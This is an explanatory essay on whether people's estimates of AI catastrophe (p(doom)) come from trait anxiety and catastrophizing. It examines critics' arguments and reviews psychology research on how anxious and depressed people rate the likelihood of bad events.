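# Trait anxiety, catastrophizing and estimates of AI risk

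## What does it mean to say that AI worry comes from an anxious temperament?

Some AI researchers, and many people who follow their work, think that advanced AI might kill everyone or wreck civilization beyond repair. The probability that a person assigns to such a catastrophe is their AI risk estimate, informally called p(doom). Published estimates range from well under 1% to above 95%. Many of the people who made these estimates have read the same papers and used the same AI systems, so part of the difference may come from the people themselves, including their temperament. Anxious and depressed people tend to rate bad events as more likely than other people do, and some critics conclude that a high AI risk estimate mostly reflects the estimator's anxiety and is therefore too high.

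In The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, a p(doom) of 0.1 means that someone sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades. The psychology news site PsyPost uses a wider definition that also counts an irreversible collapse of civilization. Two people with the same number may therefore have different events in mind, and this probably explains some of the spread in estimates. But it can't fully explain the gap between someone who says 95% and Yann LeCun, who called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" when he was head of AI research at Meta (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023).

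### The charge as critics make it

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, gives the most intimate version of this claim. He writes on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI extinction took place, and has belonged to the community around it since 2011. He begins with his father's theory that people who can't face their own death push the fear out onto the world, and so turn plausible concerns into the end of everything. Valentine doubts that mortality is the whole story. He suggests that many very smart people may also carry a trauma from infancy, before they had words or a sense of separate objects. The pain would color how the whole world looks to them, and talk of doom would be an adult's way of crying to be held. In his account, when such people meet and agree on how terrible things are, each feels heard for a moment but nobody feels comforted, so the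 talk gets louder.

He hedges this heavily. He thinks the AI problem is real, says he is not sure that anything like this is going on, and had preordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing for the grimmest view. He also admits that a community free of such trauma might have trouble proving it. He wants people to revisit the question in January 2028. If the situation still seems ever more dire by then, but no doom has occurred, he thinks they should consider that "internal emotional work" matters more than AI strategy. Commenters disputed both the trauma model and the date.

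Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) also presents a loose form of the idea that people project their fears onto AI. It holds that tales of AI seizing resources and manipulating people reflect people more than they do language models.

Another LessWrong post, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, compares people who expect an AI catastrophe with patients who have paranoid personality disorder or persecutory delusions, arguing that both see a hidden enemy waiting to betray them. It also draws on obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder (persistent worry, about many things, that a person finds hard to stop), describing a sufferer who fixates on the worst case, reads more AI news, and finds the worst case more convincing each time. It mentions schizotypal personality disorder, schizophrenia and mania as well.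 The post offers no measurements of anyone who expects an AI catastrophe. The conditions also differ a good deal from one another, so evidence about anxious people does not automatically apply to people with paranoia or mania.

The mildest version, which doesn't treat worriers as ill or wounded, comes from *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. It appeals to a tendency all humans share to look for problems whether or not they exist. On this account, wary ancestors outlived less watchful ones and passed their wariness on. But a bias that everyone has can explain why one person says 2% and another says 50% only if some people have more of it than others. The essay's examples also concern lost jobs and uprooted workers, not extinction. Its main authority is Adam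 Smith, whose observation that pain is a more pungent sensation than pleasure is about how bad a loss feels, not how likely it is.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes the claim about likelihood in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often the world ends, a probability for such an event is essentially a measure of somebody's confidence. He thinks these estimates tend to run high because people treat what they can easily picture as likely (the availability bias), dwell on the negative, and see prophets of doom as serious and responsible. He groups annihilation by AI with the Y2K bug, the software fault that many people expected to cripple the world's computers on January 1, 2000. His case also rests on arguments about AI itself, for instance that a designed intelligence need not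 have the lust for power that evolution gave humans.

David Shapiro used to belong to the AI safety movement and made the charge as he was leaving it. Writing as daveshap in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, he names negativity bias as the primary mechanism and social status as the second. He draws on his own experience of status, describing the thrill of going viral for saying that AI might kill everyone.

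Some critics explain AI worry by status or money rather than temperament. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that companies that warn of doom can push regulation onto their competitors, impress investors or pose as saviors. He also argues that a researcher who wins attention with a mild warning may go on to a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent with it. None of this requires an anxious temperament. Ng adds that the motives of any particular person are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about the policies.

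In the versions of the charge that don't involve incentives, something in the person that was there before they heard of AI risk raises their estimate of it. Infant trauma is very hard to test for, and a bias common to all humans doesn't explain why people's estimates differ. The most testable version concerns ordinary, stable differences in how anxious people are.

### Anxiety, probability and calibration

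Trait anxiety is a person's stable tendency to feel anxious and see threat. Someone high in it worries before most flights, most exams and most calls from the school, year after year. State anxiety is what a person feels in the moment, as when a normally calm passenger's pulse races because the plane drops. Neuroticism is a broader personality trait, the tendency to feel negative emotions, and trait anxiety is a large part of it. A person high in neuroticism may also anger quickly or brood for a week over a curt email.

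Catastrophizing means imagining ever worse outcomes of a problem and treating the worst as likely or unbearable. An employee whose boss asks for a meeting might, within a minute, imagine being fired, losing the house and growing old in poverty. The clinical term describes a habit of thought, but in everyday speech people use the word for any grim forecast they disagree with, which assumes that the forecast is wrong. A climber who imagines a similar sequence after noticing a frayed rope may be right.

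"Likely or unbearable" covers two judgments, how likely an event is and how bad it would be if it happened. Someone can think a plane crash almost impossible and still refuse to fly because the crash would be so horrible. An AI risk estimate should contain only the probability, but the two judgments are easy to confuse here because nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be about as bad as anything could be.

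Probability bias is the tendency of people with more anxious or depressive symptoms to rate negative events as more likely, and positive events as less likely, than others do. For example, a firm's anxious employees might put their chance of losing their jobs this year at 20% on average, while calm colleagues in the same kinds of job put it at 8%. We can't tell from this difference alone which group is closer to the truth, so the word "bias" is a little misleading.

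Someone has to count the layoffs to find out which group was well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and miscalibrated probabilities can be too high or too low. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about three in ten of the days for which she says 30%. If a fifth of the firm's staff lose their jobs, at the same rate in both groups, then the anxious employees were well calibrated and the calm ones were not.

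Nobody can do this count for AI catastrophe, because humanity goes extinct once or not at all, which is Pinker's point about replaying history. The lack of a record probably explains some of the appeal of arguments from temperament, since a critic who cannot check an estimate against past outcomes can still examine the person who made it. Low estimates cannot be checked this way either.

### Four claims in a chain

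People usually make the charge in one breath, as if "they're just anxious" were a single claim. It contains at least four.

1. Anxious people give higher probabilities for bad events than other people do.
2. This difference extends to AI catastrophe.
3. People with high AI risk estimates are more anxious than other people.
4. So their estimates are too high.

Different evidence bears on each, and each can be true while the next is false.

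Many everyday worries concern self-referent events, meaning events a person rates as happening to themselves, such as their own illness, divorce or dismissal. An AI catastrophe would happen to everybody at once. An anxious woman might put her own risk of cancer at twice the figure her calm sister gives for herself, yet agree with her about the chance of a large asteroid strike this century. If anxious judgment generally works like that, the first claim is true but has no bearing on AI.

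Even if anxiety raises estimates of AI catastrophe, anxious people could be scarce among those with the highest estimates, because other things also raise estimates and some of them may be more common among calm people. An invented population of 1,000 people illustrates this. Each cell gives the number of people and the AI risk estimate they share.

| | Anxious | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 450 people, 4% | 450 people, 2% |
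| AI specialists | 25 people, 22% | 75 people, 20% |

In both rows, anxious people give estimates two percentage points higher than calm people do, and across the whole thousand they average 4.9%, compared with 4.6% for the calm. The second claim is therefore true of this population. But only a quarter of the hundred people who say 20% or more are anxious, compared with half of everyone else, so the third claim is false. These specialists reached their high estimates in some other way, perhaps by working through technical arguments, and the work happened to attract calm people.

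The third claim can be true even if the first two are false. A person might read about AI, decide that things look bad, and become anxious. Some of the best-known critics of doom talk believe this is happening. LeCun warns, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that doom narratives are already harming teenagers' mental health. Earlier, he and François Chollet, another AI researcher, worried that people who come to see catastrophe as inevitable may grow anxious or depressed and stop looking for solutions, according to The Decoder. LeCun also holds that the fear a risk causes is no reason to dismiss the risk. If they are right, a survey could find that people with high estimates are more anxious even though temperament had no effect on their estimates. The distinction between trait and state anxiety matters a good deal here, because a researcher who asks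 people how anxious they feel this week will measure anxiety caused by the belief as well as any that contributed to it.

That leaves the step from the third claim to the fourth, which is the one critics care about. Suppose people with high estimates are more anxious, and were before they heard of AI risk. Say they average 20% and calm people average 2%. If the evidence supports 5%, the anxious group's estimate is too high. If it supports 20%, the calm group's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and if it supports 40%, both are too low. Comparing the groups doesn't show which of these is true. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has a similar explanation for the other side. It attributes disbelief in AI risk to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. On this account, people who expect to grow old and see their children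 grow old find a warning of extinction hard to reconcile with that expectation, so they look for other reasons why scientists would give one, such as money or attention.

Some critics don't make the inference. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, takes it as settled that the warnings are wrong and asks only why people make them. Here psychology explains an error the critic believes they have found on other grounds, and the explanation is only as good as those grounds. The fourth claim is more ambitious. It needs the psychology itself to give someone who is still undecided a reason to lower their estimate, and some idea of how far. The size of the reduction matters because a person who goes from 20% to 15% on account of an anxious temperament still thinks there is about a one in seven chance that AI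 ends in catastrophe.

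## How much higher do anxious and depressed people rate the chance of bad events?

Anxious and depressed people rate bad events as more likely than other people do, which supports the first claim in the chain. The size of the difference depends a good deal on how researchers ask, and for anxiety it is usually modest. Much of the evidence comes from students rating how likely each event on a list is to happen to them.

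### How researchers score a probability bias

Booth and Sharma (2020), in *Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events*, gave a typical questionnaire to four samples of students at the University of Kent in England, 857 people in total. Each student rated how likely 40 events were to happen to them. Half were good, such as finding true love or becoming very wealthy, and half were bad, such as failing a course, getting cancer or becoming homeless. The seven possible answers ran from "Would never happen to me" (scored 1) through "Might happen, might not" to "Would definitely happen to me" (scored 7). A student's probability bias score was their average rating for the bad events minus their average for the good ones. The students also filled in questionnaires about their anxiety and depression.

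Because the difference score subtracts the ratings of good events from the ratings of bad ones, it can be high either because someone thinks bad events are likely or because they think good events are unlikely. Suppose Anna rates bad events 4 on average and good events 5, for a score of −1, while Ben rates bad events 4 and good events 3, for a score of +1. Ben's score is more pessimistic even though he and Anna think bad events are equally likely. An AI risk estimate concerns only a bad event, so the ratings of bad events are a better guide to it than the difference score. Researchers often prefer the difference score because it tends to correlate more strongly with symptoms. In the Kent samples, trait anxiety correlated between 0.52 and 0.58 with the difference score, but between 0.41 and 0.49 with the ratings of bad events alone.

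A correlation of 0 means that people's anxiety doesn't help predict their ratings, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. A common figure for anxiety is 0.3. Someone whose anxiety is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above average is more anxious than about 84% of people. With a correlation of 0.3, we should expect this person's ratings of bad events to be only 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 62% of people's.

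If you pick two people at random, the more anxious one will give the higher rating about 60% of the time when the correlation is 0.3 and about 67% of the time when it is 0.5. The figure would be 50% if anxiety and ratings were unrelated. Anxiety accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings at a correlation of 0.3 (the square of 0.3) and 25% at 0.5. At either correlation, many anxious people give lower ratings than many calm people.

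### Stöber's disguised experiments

People who have just answered questions about worry may guess that the researchers expect pessimistic forecasts, and so give them. Stöber (1997), in *Trait Anxiety and Pessimistic Appraisal of Risk and Chance*, tried to prevent this by telling 68 students in Berlin, most of them psychology undergraduates, that they were helping to prepare a later study of "creativity and memory for text material".

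The students read 20 short first-person stories, 15 about bad events and 5 about good ones. Each story had two gaps. The students imagined themselves in the narrator's place and filled each gap with whichever of four answers seemed most plausible. In one story, the narrator is too tired to carry a bicycle upstairs and locks it in the yard, where somebody tries to steal it and damages it. The students chose how badly the thief damaged it, from "a little" to "very much", and how often something like this had happened to the narrator before, from "once" to "quite often". Stöber used one gap to measure how bad the event seemed to the students and the other to measure how likely it seemed. (The bicycle story measures probability only indirectly, since the second gap is about how often something has already happened.) Most of the other stories were on a similar everyday scale, with an unfriendly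 waiter, a late letter and a shady banker who disappears with the narrator's money.

Before the stories, the students listened to nine minutes of music, on the pretext that the experimenters needed a piece that supports a creative state of mind. One group heard Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which an earlier researcher had used to make people anxious, and the other heard a piece by Fauré that he had used to leave their mood neutral. The students filled in the trait half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a widely used anxiety questionnaire, only after the stories. In interviews at the end, no student had guessed that the stories were connected to the music or to anxiety.

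The Stravinsky listeners reported feeling more anxious than the Fauré listeners, but the two groups completed the stories in practically the same way, with average choices of 2.29 and 2.30 on the four-point scale. Trait anxiety, however, correlated 0.25 with an overall score that combined probability and cost and counted the good events in reverse. In a second experiment, with 60 students and equal numbers of good and bad stories, the correlation was 0.38, and the music again had no effect. For probability alone, the correlations were 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. For the bad events alone, with probability and cost combined, they were 0.18 in the first, which was not statistically significant, and 0.35 in the second.

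These samples are small, so the true correlation behind the 0.25 could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.46, and the one behind the 0.38 anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.58. But the disguise makes it hard to attribute the result to students wanting to please the experimenter.

The music result is weaker evidence. The difference in mood was moderate, and it had gone by the time the students finished the stories, about half an hour later. Stöber checked the first ten stories separately and found no effect there either. Other researchers had shifted probability ratings with words, for example by asking people to imagine unpleasant events, and he suspected that this works by making people think of particular bad things. So a frightening article might change people's judgments, even though the mild anxiety caused by music did not change these students' judgments.

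Anxious people are often depressed too, so Stöber also measured depression in his second experiment. Anxiety and depression correlated at 0.77 among his 60 students. Depression correlated at only 0.19 with the overall score, which was not significant. He then recalculated each trait's correlation with the score while holding the other trait constant. The correlation for anxiety stayed at 0.38, while the one for depression became slightly negative, at −0.18. Stöber concluded that the effect came from anxiety and not from depression.

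### The Probability Bias Measure

In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found much higher correlations using an undisguised questionnaire. At Sabancı University in Istanbul, 228 students rated 127 events on the same seven-point verbal scale that the Kent students used. The researchers kept 12 good and 12 bad events for the finished questionnaire. Ratings of the 12 bad events correlated 0.52 with anxious symptoms and 0.64 with depressive symptoms.

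These correlations imply that a student whose anxious symptoms were one standard deviation above average would typically rate the bad events a little under half a step higher than the average student did. For depressive symptoms, the difference would be a little over half a step. One step is the distance between "Might happen, might not" and "Might happen to me". The average student in Istanbul rated the good events about half a step more likely than the bad ones. A student one standard deviation above average in anxiety would typically have rated the two about equally likely, so the bias score at that level mostly reflected a lack of the usual optimism.

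The 0.52 and 0.64 are probably too high for other people, because the researchers kept events whose ratings correlated clearly with symptoms and mood, while also trying to cover a range of topics. Some of those correlations will have been high partly by luck in that sample. In a fresh sample of 170 students, the correlation between the bias score and anxious symptoms was 0.34, down from 0.44 in the first sample. It was 0.28 when students answered again about four weeks later. The correlation with depressive symptoms fell from 0.66 to 0.59 to 0.51 across the same three measurements. Chance could explain some of the decline, but selecting events this way would also produce one. The lower figures are also closer to what Booth and colleagues say they routinely see, which is 0.3 or more for anxiety and 0.4 or more for depression.

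The students' bias scores, however, were very stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two occasions. That is hard to explain if the scores reflected a passing mood.

The selected events also look a lot like symptoms. The bad ones include "People will think you're a failure", "You will feel inferior to others" and "You will go crazy". A depressed student who feels inferior to others every day is describing her present more than predicting her future when she rates that event as likely. One of the good events is having lots of energy and enthusiasm, which many depressed people lack. Some of the high correlation with depression must come from asking about the same experiences twice, once as symptoms and once as predictions. Questions about an earthquake or an AI catastrophe don't overlap with a depression questionnaire like this, so I expect a weaker correlation there.

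The bad events on the questionnaire are also mostly social, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. This probably matters, because Fung, Yip and Alden (2019), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, found that socially anxious people give higher estimates for bad social events but not for other bad events. The raters were a narrow group too. Students at Sabancı are richer, more urban and more left-liberal than students elsewhere in Turkey, and the Kent students were mostly young women. Older people may care more about illness than embarrassment. Only 17 of the first 228 Sabancı students reported a diagnosis of depression or an anxiety disorder, and nobody has yet tested the Istanbul questionnaire on patients.

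Another worry is that gloomy people may simply choose the gloomier answer to any question. Booth, Gönül and colleagues (2025), in *A behavioural test of depression-related probability bias*, tried to get around this by timing people instead of asking for their estimates. They had 112 Turkish students, and then 117 members of online groups for people with depression and anxiety, respond to sentences saying that good or bad events might happen. People with more depressive symptoms responded relatively quickly to the bad sentences and relatively slowly to the good ones, although the effect was only marginal among the students. If the timing reflected beliefs about probability, the effect should have depended on how probable the sentence made the event sound, but it didn't. The researchers reported that the two studies failed to demonstrate the bias convincingly.

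There is some evidence that anxious students' ratings reflect more than a habit of picking gloomy answers. Students in one of the Kent samples also rated the same events for an imaginary classmate, and the anxious students were no gloomier than the others about the classmate's future. Such a habit should have affected those ratings too.

### Anxiety or depression?

Stöber found a link with anxiety and hardly any with depression, while the Istanbul students showed a stronger link with depression. The table compares their correlations with those from Kent. Stöber's Berlin figures are for the overall score, which includes cost, and the others are for the probability bias score.

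| Students | Anxiety questionnaire | Correlation with anxiety | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, second experiment (60) | State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, trait half | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Istanbul, first sample (228) | Beck Anxiety Inventory, past week | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Istanbul, second sample (170) | Beck Anxiety Inventory, past week | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Kent, four samples (857) | State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, trait half | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
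| Kent, the same four samples | Beck Anxiety Inventory, trait version | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.40 to 0.55 |

The Kent students' results are the most informative because the students filled in two anxiety questionnaires. Anxiety as measured by the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory was more strongly linked to the bias score than depression was in three of the four samples. When anxiety was measured by the Beck questionnaire, which covers symptoms such as nervousness and a feeling of choking, depression had the stronger link in all four. The people and their forecasts were the same in both comparisons, so much of the disagreement between the Berlin and Istanbul results probably comes from the choice of anxiety questionnaire.

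The State-Trait Inventory does well in this comparison partly because its trait half also measures depression. According to *What Lies Beneath Trait-Anxiety?*, 13 of the 20 items belong to a depression factor, such as "I feel like a failure", and only 7 belong to an anxiety factor. Stöber himself noted the problem, citing items such as "I feel like crying". People with diagnosed depression score higher on the scale than people with anxiety disorders, and its scores correlate about equally with depression scales (0.61) and anxiety scales (0.59). For these reasons, *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* treats the scores as a measure of general negative affect, a tendency to feel bad in various ways. Tindall, Curtis and Locke (2021), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Invariance of the State-Trait Inventory*, tested a newer anxiety questionnaire on 1,064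 people and found that it was better than the State-Trait Inventory at distinguishing anxiety from other negative feelings.

This undermines Stöber's conclusion that depression did not contribute to his result. He controlled for scores on a short depression questionnaire, but his anxiety scale still contained depression items. The two scales also correlated at 0.77 in a sample of only 60 students, so the calculation could not have separated anxiety from depression very reliably.

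Some evidence also suggests that anxiety matters in its own right. Booth and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the link with anxiety "seems to be indirect", which would mean that anxious people make gloomier forecasts because of something that tends to accompany anxiety, such as depression or constant worrying. Their group's earlier results are more mixed. In 2024, Booth, Mackintosh and Hasşerbetçi reported three studies of whether worry and other repetitive negative thinking could explain the links. Probability bias had a direct relationship with depressive symptoms in all three studies and with anxious symptoms in two. When Booth and Sharma entered trait anxiety and depression together as predictors, both contributed in each of the two samples they reported, with anxiety the stronger predictor in one and depression in the other. However, they measured anxiety with the State-Trait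 Inventory, so some of what they attributed to anxiety may be due to depression.

Most of this evidence concerns people who are prone to feel bad in general, which is close to what psychologists mean by neuroticism. A critic who wants to use it against people who worry about AI should therefore look for low mood among those with high AI risk estimates at least as much as for nervousness.

### Results pooled across many studies

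*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is the closest thing to a meta-analysis of probability estimates specifically. It pooled 136 results from 9,544 people, in studies published up to April 2018. Some studies measured how fearful or anxious people generally were, and others made them afraid during the experiment. Some asked people to estimate risks, and others observed how they gambled.

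Across the 43 results on how likely people thought a risky outcome was, the average correlation with fear or anxiety was 0.17. The average is 0.22 if you count each of the 19 independent groups of participants only once. Both averages are less than half the 0.52 from Istanbul. With correlations of this size, you would win the earlier bet on two people picked at random about 55 to 57% of the time.

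The pooled figure mixes lasting anxiety with brief, artificial fear, so it doesn't measure trait anxiety alone, and it leaves out depression. But it comes from many laboratories using many different questionnaires, whose events were not all chosen for their correlation with symptoms. For the link between anxiety and the perceived chance of bad events in general, about 0.2 to 0.3 seems a better guess than 0.5.

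Patients may differ more from other people than anxious students do. Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.33 in studies that compared people with anxiety disorders to healthy people, and 0.16 in studies that measured anxiety in the general population. Both averages include gambling tasks as well as probability estimates. The results for patients ranged from −0.15 to 0.84, so the average is a poor guide to what the next study of patients would find.

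*Interpretation Biases in Anxiety*, a larger meta-analysis, covers a related but different tendency: how people interpret ambiguous situations. If a friend walks past you in the street without a greeting, you might think that she is angry with you or that she was looking at her phone. Across 295 samples and 1,450 comparisons, anxious people tended more toward the negative interpretation, with an average difference of 0.48 standard deviations (g = 0.48). This means the average anxious person interprets things more negatively than about 68% of non-anxious people. The equivalent correlation would be roughly 0.23 if the two groups were equally large.

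That is close to the pooled figure for probability estimates, but it can't be used in its place, because deciding what a friend's silence means is a judgment about something that has already happened. A person could read every silence as anger and still give an ordinary estimate of the chance of losing the friendship. The interpretation effect was also about the same size in patients and in people without a diagnosis, whereas the results for risk differed between the two groups.

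### Verbal and numerical answers

Booth and colleagues did not ask the Kent and Istanbul students for numerical probabilities, such as a 75% chance, because earlier research suggested that the bias gets weaker when people give a number instead of choosing a phrase like "quite likely". They cite papers by Mitte (2007) on anxiety and risky decisions and by Nesse and Klaas (1994) on patients with anxiety disorders. Wake and colleagues list the Nesse and Klaas result in their meta-analysis as a correlation of exactly zero.

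Booth and colleagues suggest that numbers may lead people to approach the task more analytically and mathematically. Anxious people may also use the words differently. If an anxious person and a calm person both put the chance of a car accident at 20%, the anxious one could say it "might happen" and the calm one that it "might not". A verbal scale would then show a difference between them even though they agree about the probability.

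Both explanations matter for AI risk estimates because people state p(doom) as a number. The larger correlations in this literature come from a format that seems to exaggerate the difference between anxious and calm people, at least compared with numerical estimates. We also can't convert the half step in the Istanbul study directly into percentage points, because "might happen to me" could mean 30% to one student and 60% to another.

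## Does the effect cover all dangers or mainly threats to oneself?

Nearly all the bad events in these questionnaires would happen to the person answering, so the ratings are relevant to AI risk estimates only if anxious people are also more pessimistic about the wider world. On the evidence so far, they are more pessimistic about many kinds of personal misfortune, especially those they already fear, but not reliably so about the wider world.

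### Oneself and another person

Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, summarize their 1983 study. Anxious patients, depressed patients and people with neither condition rated how likely various events were to happen to themselves and to someone else. Both groups of patients rated the bad events as more likely than the healthy group did. The patients also gave significantly higher ratings for themselves than for the other person, while the healthy group gave similar ratings for both. The groups did not differ significantly on good events.

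In their 1987 study, Butler and Mathews picked students at random from three Oxford colleges, and 57 gave complete answers. When the study began, 31 of them were four weeks away from a major university examination, usually about eight three-hour papers that alone decided their grades. The other 26 had no examination coming up. Everyone answered the questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, so the examination candidates answered it the second time on the day before their examination started.

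The questionnaire listed 48 events, half good and half bad, and the students rated the likelihood of each on a nine-point scale. The events came in pairs, one about the student and one about someone else. For example, students rated their own chance of doing far better than they could have hoped in their next exam, and the chance that "Sam", who was sitting the same exam, would do much better than expected. Butler and Mathews always named a specific person so that students wouldn't rate people in general. Two-thirds of the events concerned exams, and the rest were other things that might happen to a student, such as accidentally damaging a friend's tape recorder.

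Students with high trait anxiety tended to rate bad events as more likely to happen to themselves, and good events as less likely, than students with low trait anxiety did. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings for Sam and the other named people. This pattern held for exam and non-exam events, on both occasions, and whether or not the student had an exam coming up. It was statistically significant (p < 0.0005), but the individual averages did not differ significantly when Butler and Mathews compared them in pairs.

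The results for state anxiety were more mixed. As the exam approached, the candidates' average score on the state anxiety questionnaire rose from 37 to 49, while the other students' stayed at about 35. Over the same four weeks, the candidates' ratings of bad events rose relative to the other group's, and the rise was not limited to exams or to events affecting themselves. Twenty candidates answered again a week after the exam, and both their anxiety and their ratings of bad events had fallen. But on the day before the exam, the candidates rated their own exam mishaps as more likely than unrelated misfortunes, while the other students did not. Butler and Mathews concluded that trait anxiety is associated with a greater sense of personal risk in general, whereas state anxiety mostly increases the sense of risk from an approaching threat.

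Someone who has just spent a week reading frightening news about AI is in a similar position to the exam candidates. Their estimate of AI risk might rise for a while even if they are calm by temperament, and it might fall again when there is less of this news.

The Kent students' ratings of an imaginary classmate followed the same pattern. The pattern may differ in children. Dalgleish et al. found that anxious children and adolescents had a bias toward other people rather than themselves when estimating future bad events, while depressed ones showed no such bias.

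These results make it unlikely that anxious adults expect bad things to happen to everyone. But Sam's exam is also a small personal matter, and someone could be neutral about Sam's prospects and still be gloomy about war or climate change.

### Muggings and famines

*An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability* (White, McManus and Ehlers, 2008) is closer to the question about AI because it also covers events in the wider world. The study compared 43 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at a London clinic, 29 patients with other anxiety disorders, mostly panic disorder, and 35 local people who were not in psychiatric treatment. PTSD is a lasting disturbance that can follow events such as assaults, torture and serious traffic accidents. Everyone rated how likely 20 bad events were to happen in the near future, from 0 ("not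 at all likely") to 100 ("almost sure"). The table gives the average ratings.

| Type of event | PTSD | Other anxiety disorders | Not in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traumas, such as a road accident or a mugging | 33 | 24 | 17 |
| Bad life events, such as the death of a friend | 38 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad world events, such as a famine in a poor country | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| Daily hassles, such as getting caught in the rain | 41 | 40 | 45 |

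The patients with PTSD rated traumas as about twice as likely as the people not in treatment did. Their ratings were higher for the type of trauma they had been through, averaging 37, compared with 30 for the other type. Someone who had been in a car crash, for example, tended to give higher ratings to accidents than to violence.

For world events, the patients with PTSD and the people not in treatment gave almost identical ratings. The patients with other anxiety disorders gave lower ratings, but the difference was not significant. Both patient groups scored at least four times as high on anxiety and depression questionnaires as the people not in treatment. If anxious and depressed people generally took a darker view of the world, these ratings should have shown some sign of it.

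The groups were small, though, and White and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low power, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Even the 13-point gap in ratings of bad life events was not statistically significant. The true difference in world-event ratings between people with PTSD and people not in treatment could plausibly be as much as ten points in either direction, judging by the published averages and spreads. That range includes a moderate effect, but not one as large as the 16-point difference for traumas.

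The patients' later answers also complicate the result. White and colleagues gave the questionnaire again after a course of cognitive therapy, which tries to change how patients interpret events. Average ratings of accidents fell from 34 to 16, and ratings of world events fell from 42 to 29. The second drop would be surprising if PTSD had no effect on patients' views of the world. One explanation is that PTSD raises world-event ratings, but people's ratings vary too much for a comparison of small groups to show it. Another is that the patients gave lower answers to everything because they had just spent weeks learning that they overestimated danger. White and colleagues had no untreated patients answer twice, so we can't tell which is right.

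World events such as a famine in a distant country are also imperfect stand-ins for an AI catastrophe, because they would mostly leave a Londoner's own life intact, while human extinction would not. On the questionnaire, people rated how bad each event would be as well as how likely it was. Those not in treatment gave world events an average of 28 out of 100 for badness, compared with 68 for traumas.

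### Particular fears

People with a particular fear often overestimate the risk of personal events related to that fear, but of few other personal events. *Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia* (Foa, Franklin and colleagues, 1996) compared people who had a severe fear of many social situations with people who were not anxious. The people with social phobia rated bad social events as more likely and as having worse consequences, but did not overrate other bad events. After about 14 weeks and a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, their ratings of social events had moved toward normal.

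Fung and colleagues found the same division between social and non-social events in their meta-analysis of research on social anxiety. The association did not depend on people's age, gender or country, and other psychological problems could not explain it. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so there may still be a small association with non-social events.

Comparing people with social phobia to healthy people can't show whether the phobia itself matters or only the anxiety it causes. In *Specificity of cognitive biases in social phobia and their role in recovery*, McManus, Clark and Hackmann therefore added a group of equally anxious patients with a different anxiety disorder. White and colleagues cite that work as evidence that each disorder has its own pattern of misjudgment, which general anxiety can't explain.

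A study of people afraid of flying gives some idea of how much more a specific fear can shift an estimate than general anxiety can. In *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016) recruited 60 people who rated their fear of flying at 8 or more out of 10 and 55 who rated it at 2 or less. Participants imagined themselves in various situations and estimated the percentage chance of a bad outcome. One outcome was that their plane, having just taken off from a busy airport, would collide with another trying to land. Another was that lightning would set their house on fire during a thunderstorm.

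The fearful group put the chance of the flying disasters at 43% on average, compared with 13% in the other group. For bad events that had nothing to do with flying, the averages were 21% and 11%. Fear of flying therefore went with estimates more than three times as high for flying and about twice as high for everything else. (These were percentages, so answering in numbers does not always remove the difference between fearful and calm people.)

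Mavromoustakos and colleagues had not expected the difference for other events, because an earlier study of people with claustrophobia had found none. They suspect that some of the fearful flyers were also depressed or generally anxious, but they did not measure depression or general anxiety. Women also made up 87% of the fearful group and 45% of the other group, so gender could explain part of both differences.

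Even the unrelated events, like the burning house, happened to the person answering. An earlier study that Mavromoustakos and colleagues cite is a better comparison for AI. Its participants estimated facts about aviation as a whole, such as the number of people killed in commercial airline accidents, and those who were afraid of flying gave about the same figures as those who were not. So fearful flyers may expect their own plane to crash without thinking that planes crash more often in general. This is inconsistent if they consider themselves ordinary passengers, but frightened people can hold inconsistent beliefs.

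Estimating AI risk is more like estimating the number of airline deaths than the chance that one's own flight will crash, because it concerns what happens to everyone. But airline deaths are recorded, and feelings have less room to influence someone who half remembers a statistic than someone estimating the chance of an event that has never occurred.

### Evidence that the effect spreads

Some experiments have produced much broader effects. Butler and Mathews describe one from 1983, in which Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a detailed newspaper account of a death. The readers then gave higher risk estimates for all causes of death, not just those resembling the one in the story. A happy story lowered the estimates just as broadly. In another experiment from the same period, Gordon Bower used hypnosis to make people unhappy, and they rated a range of disasters as more likely.

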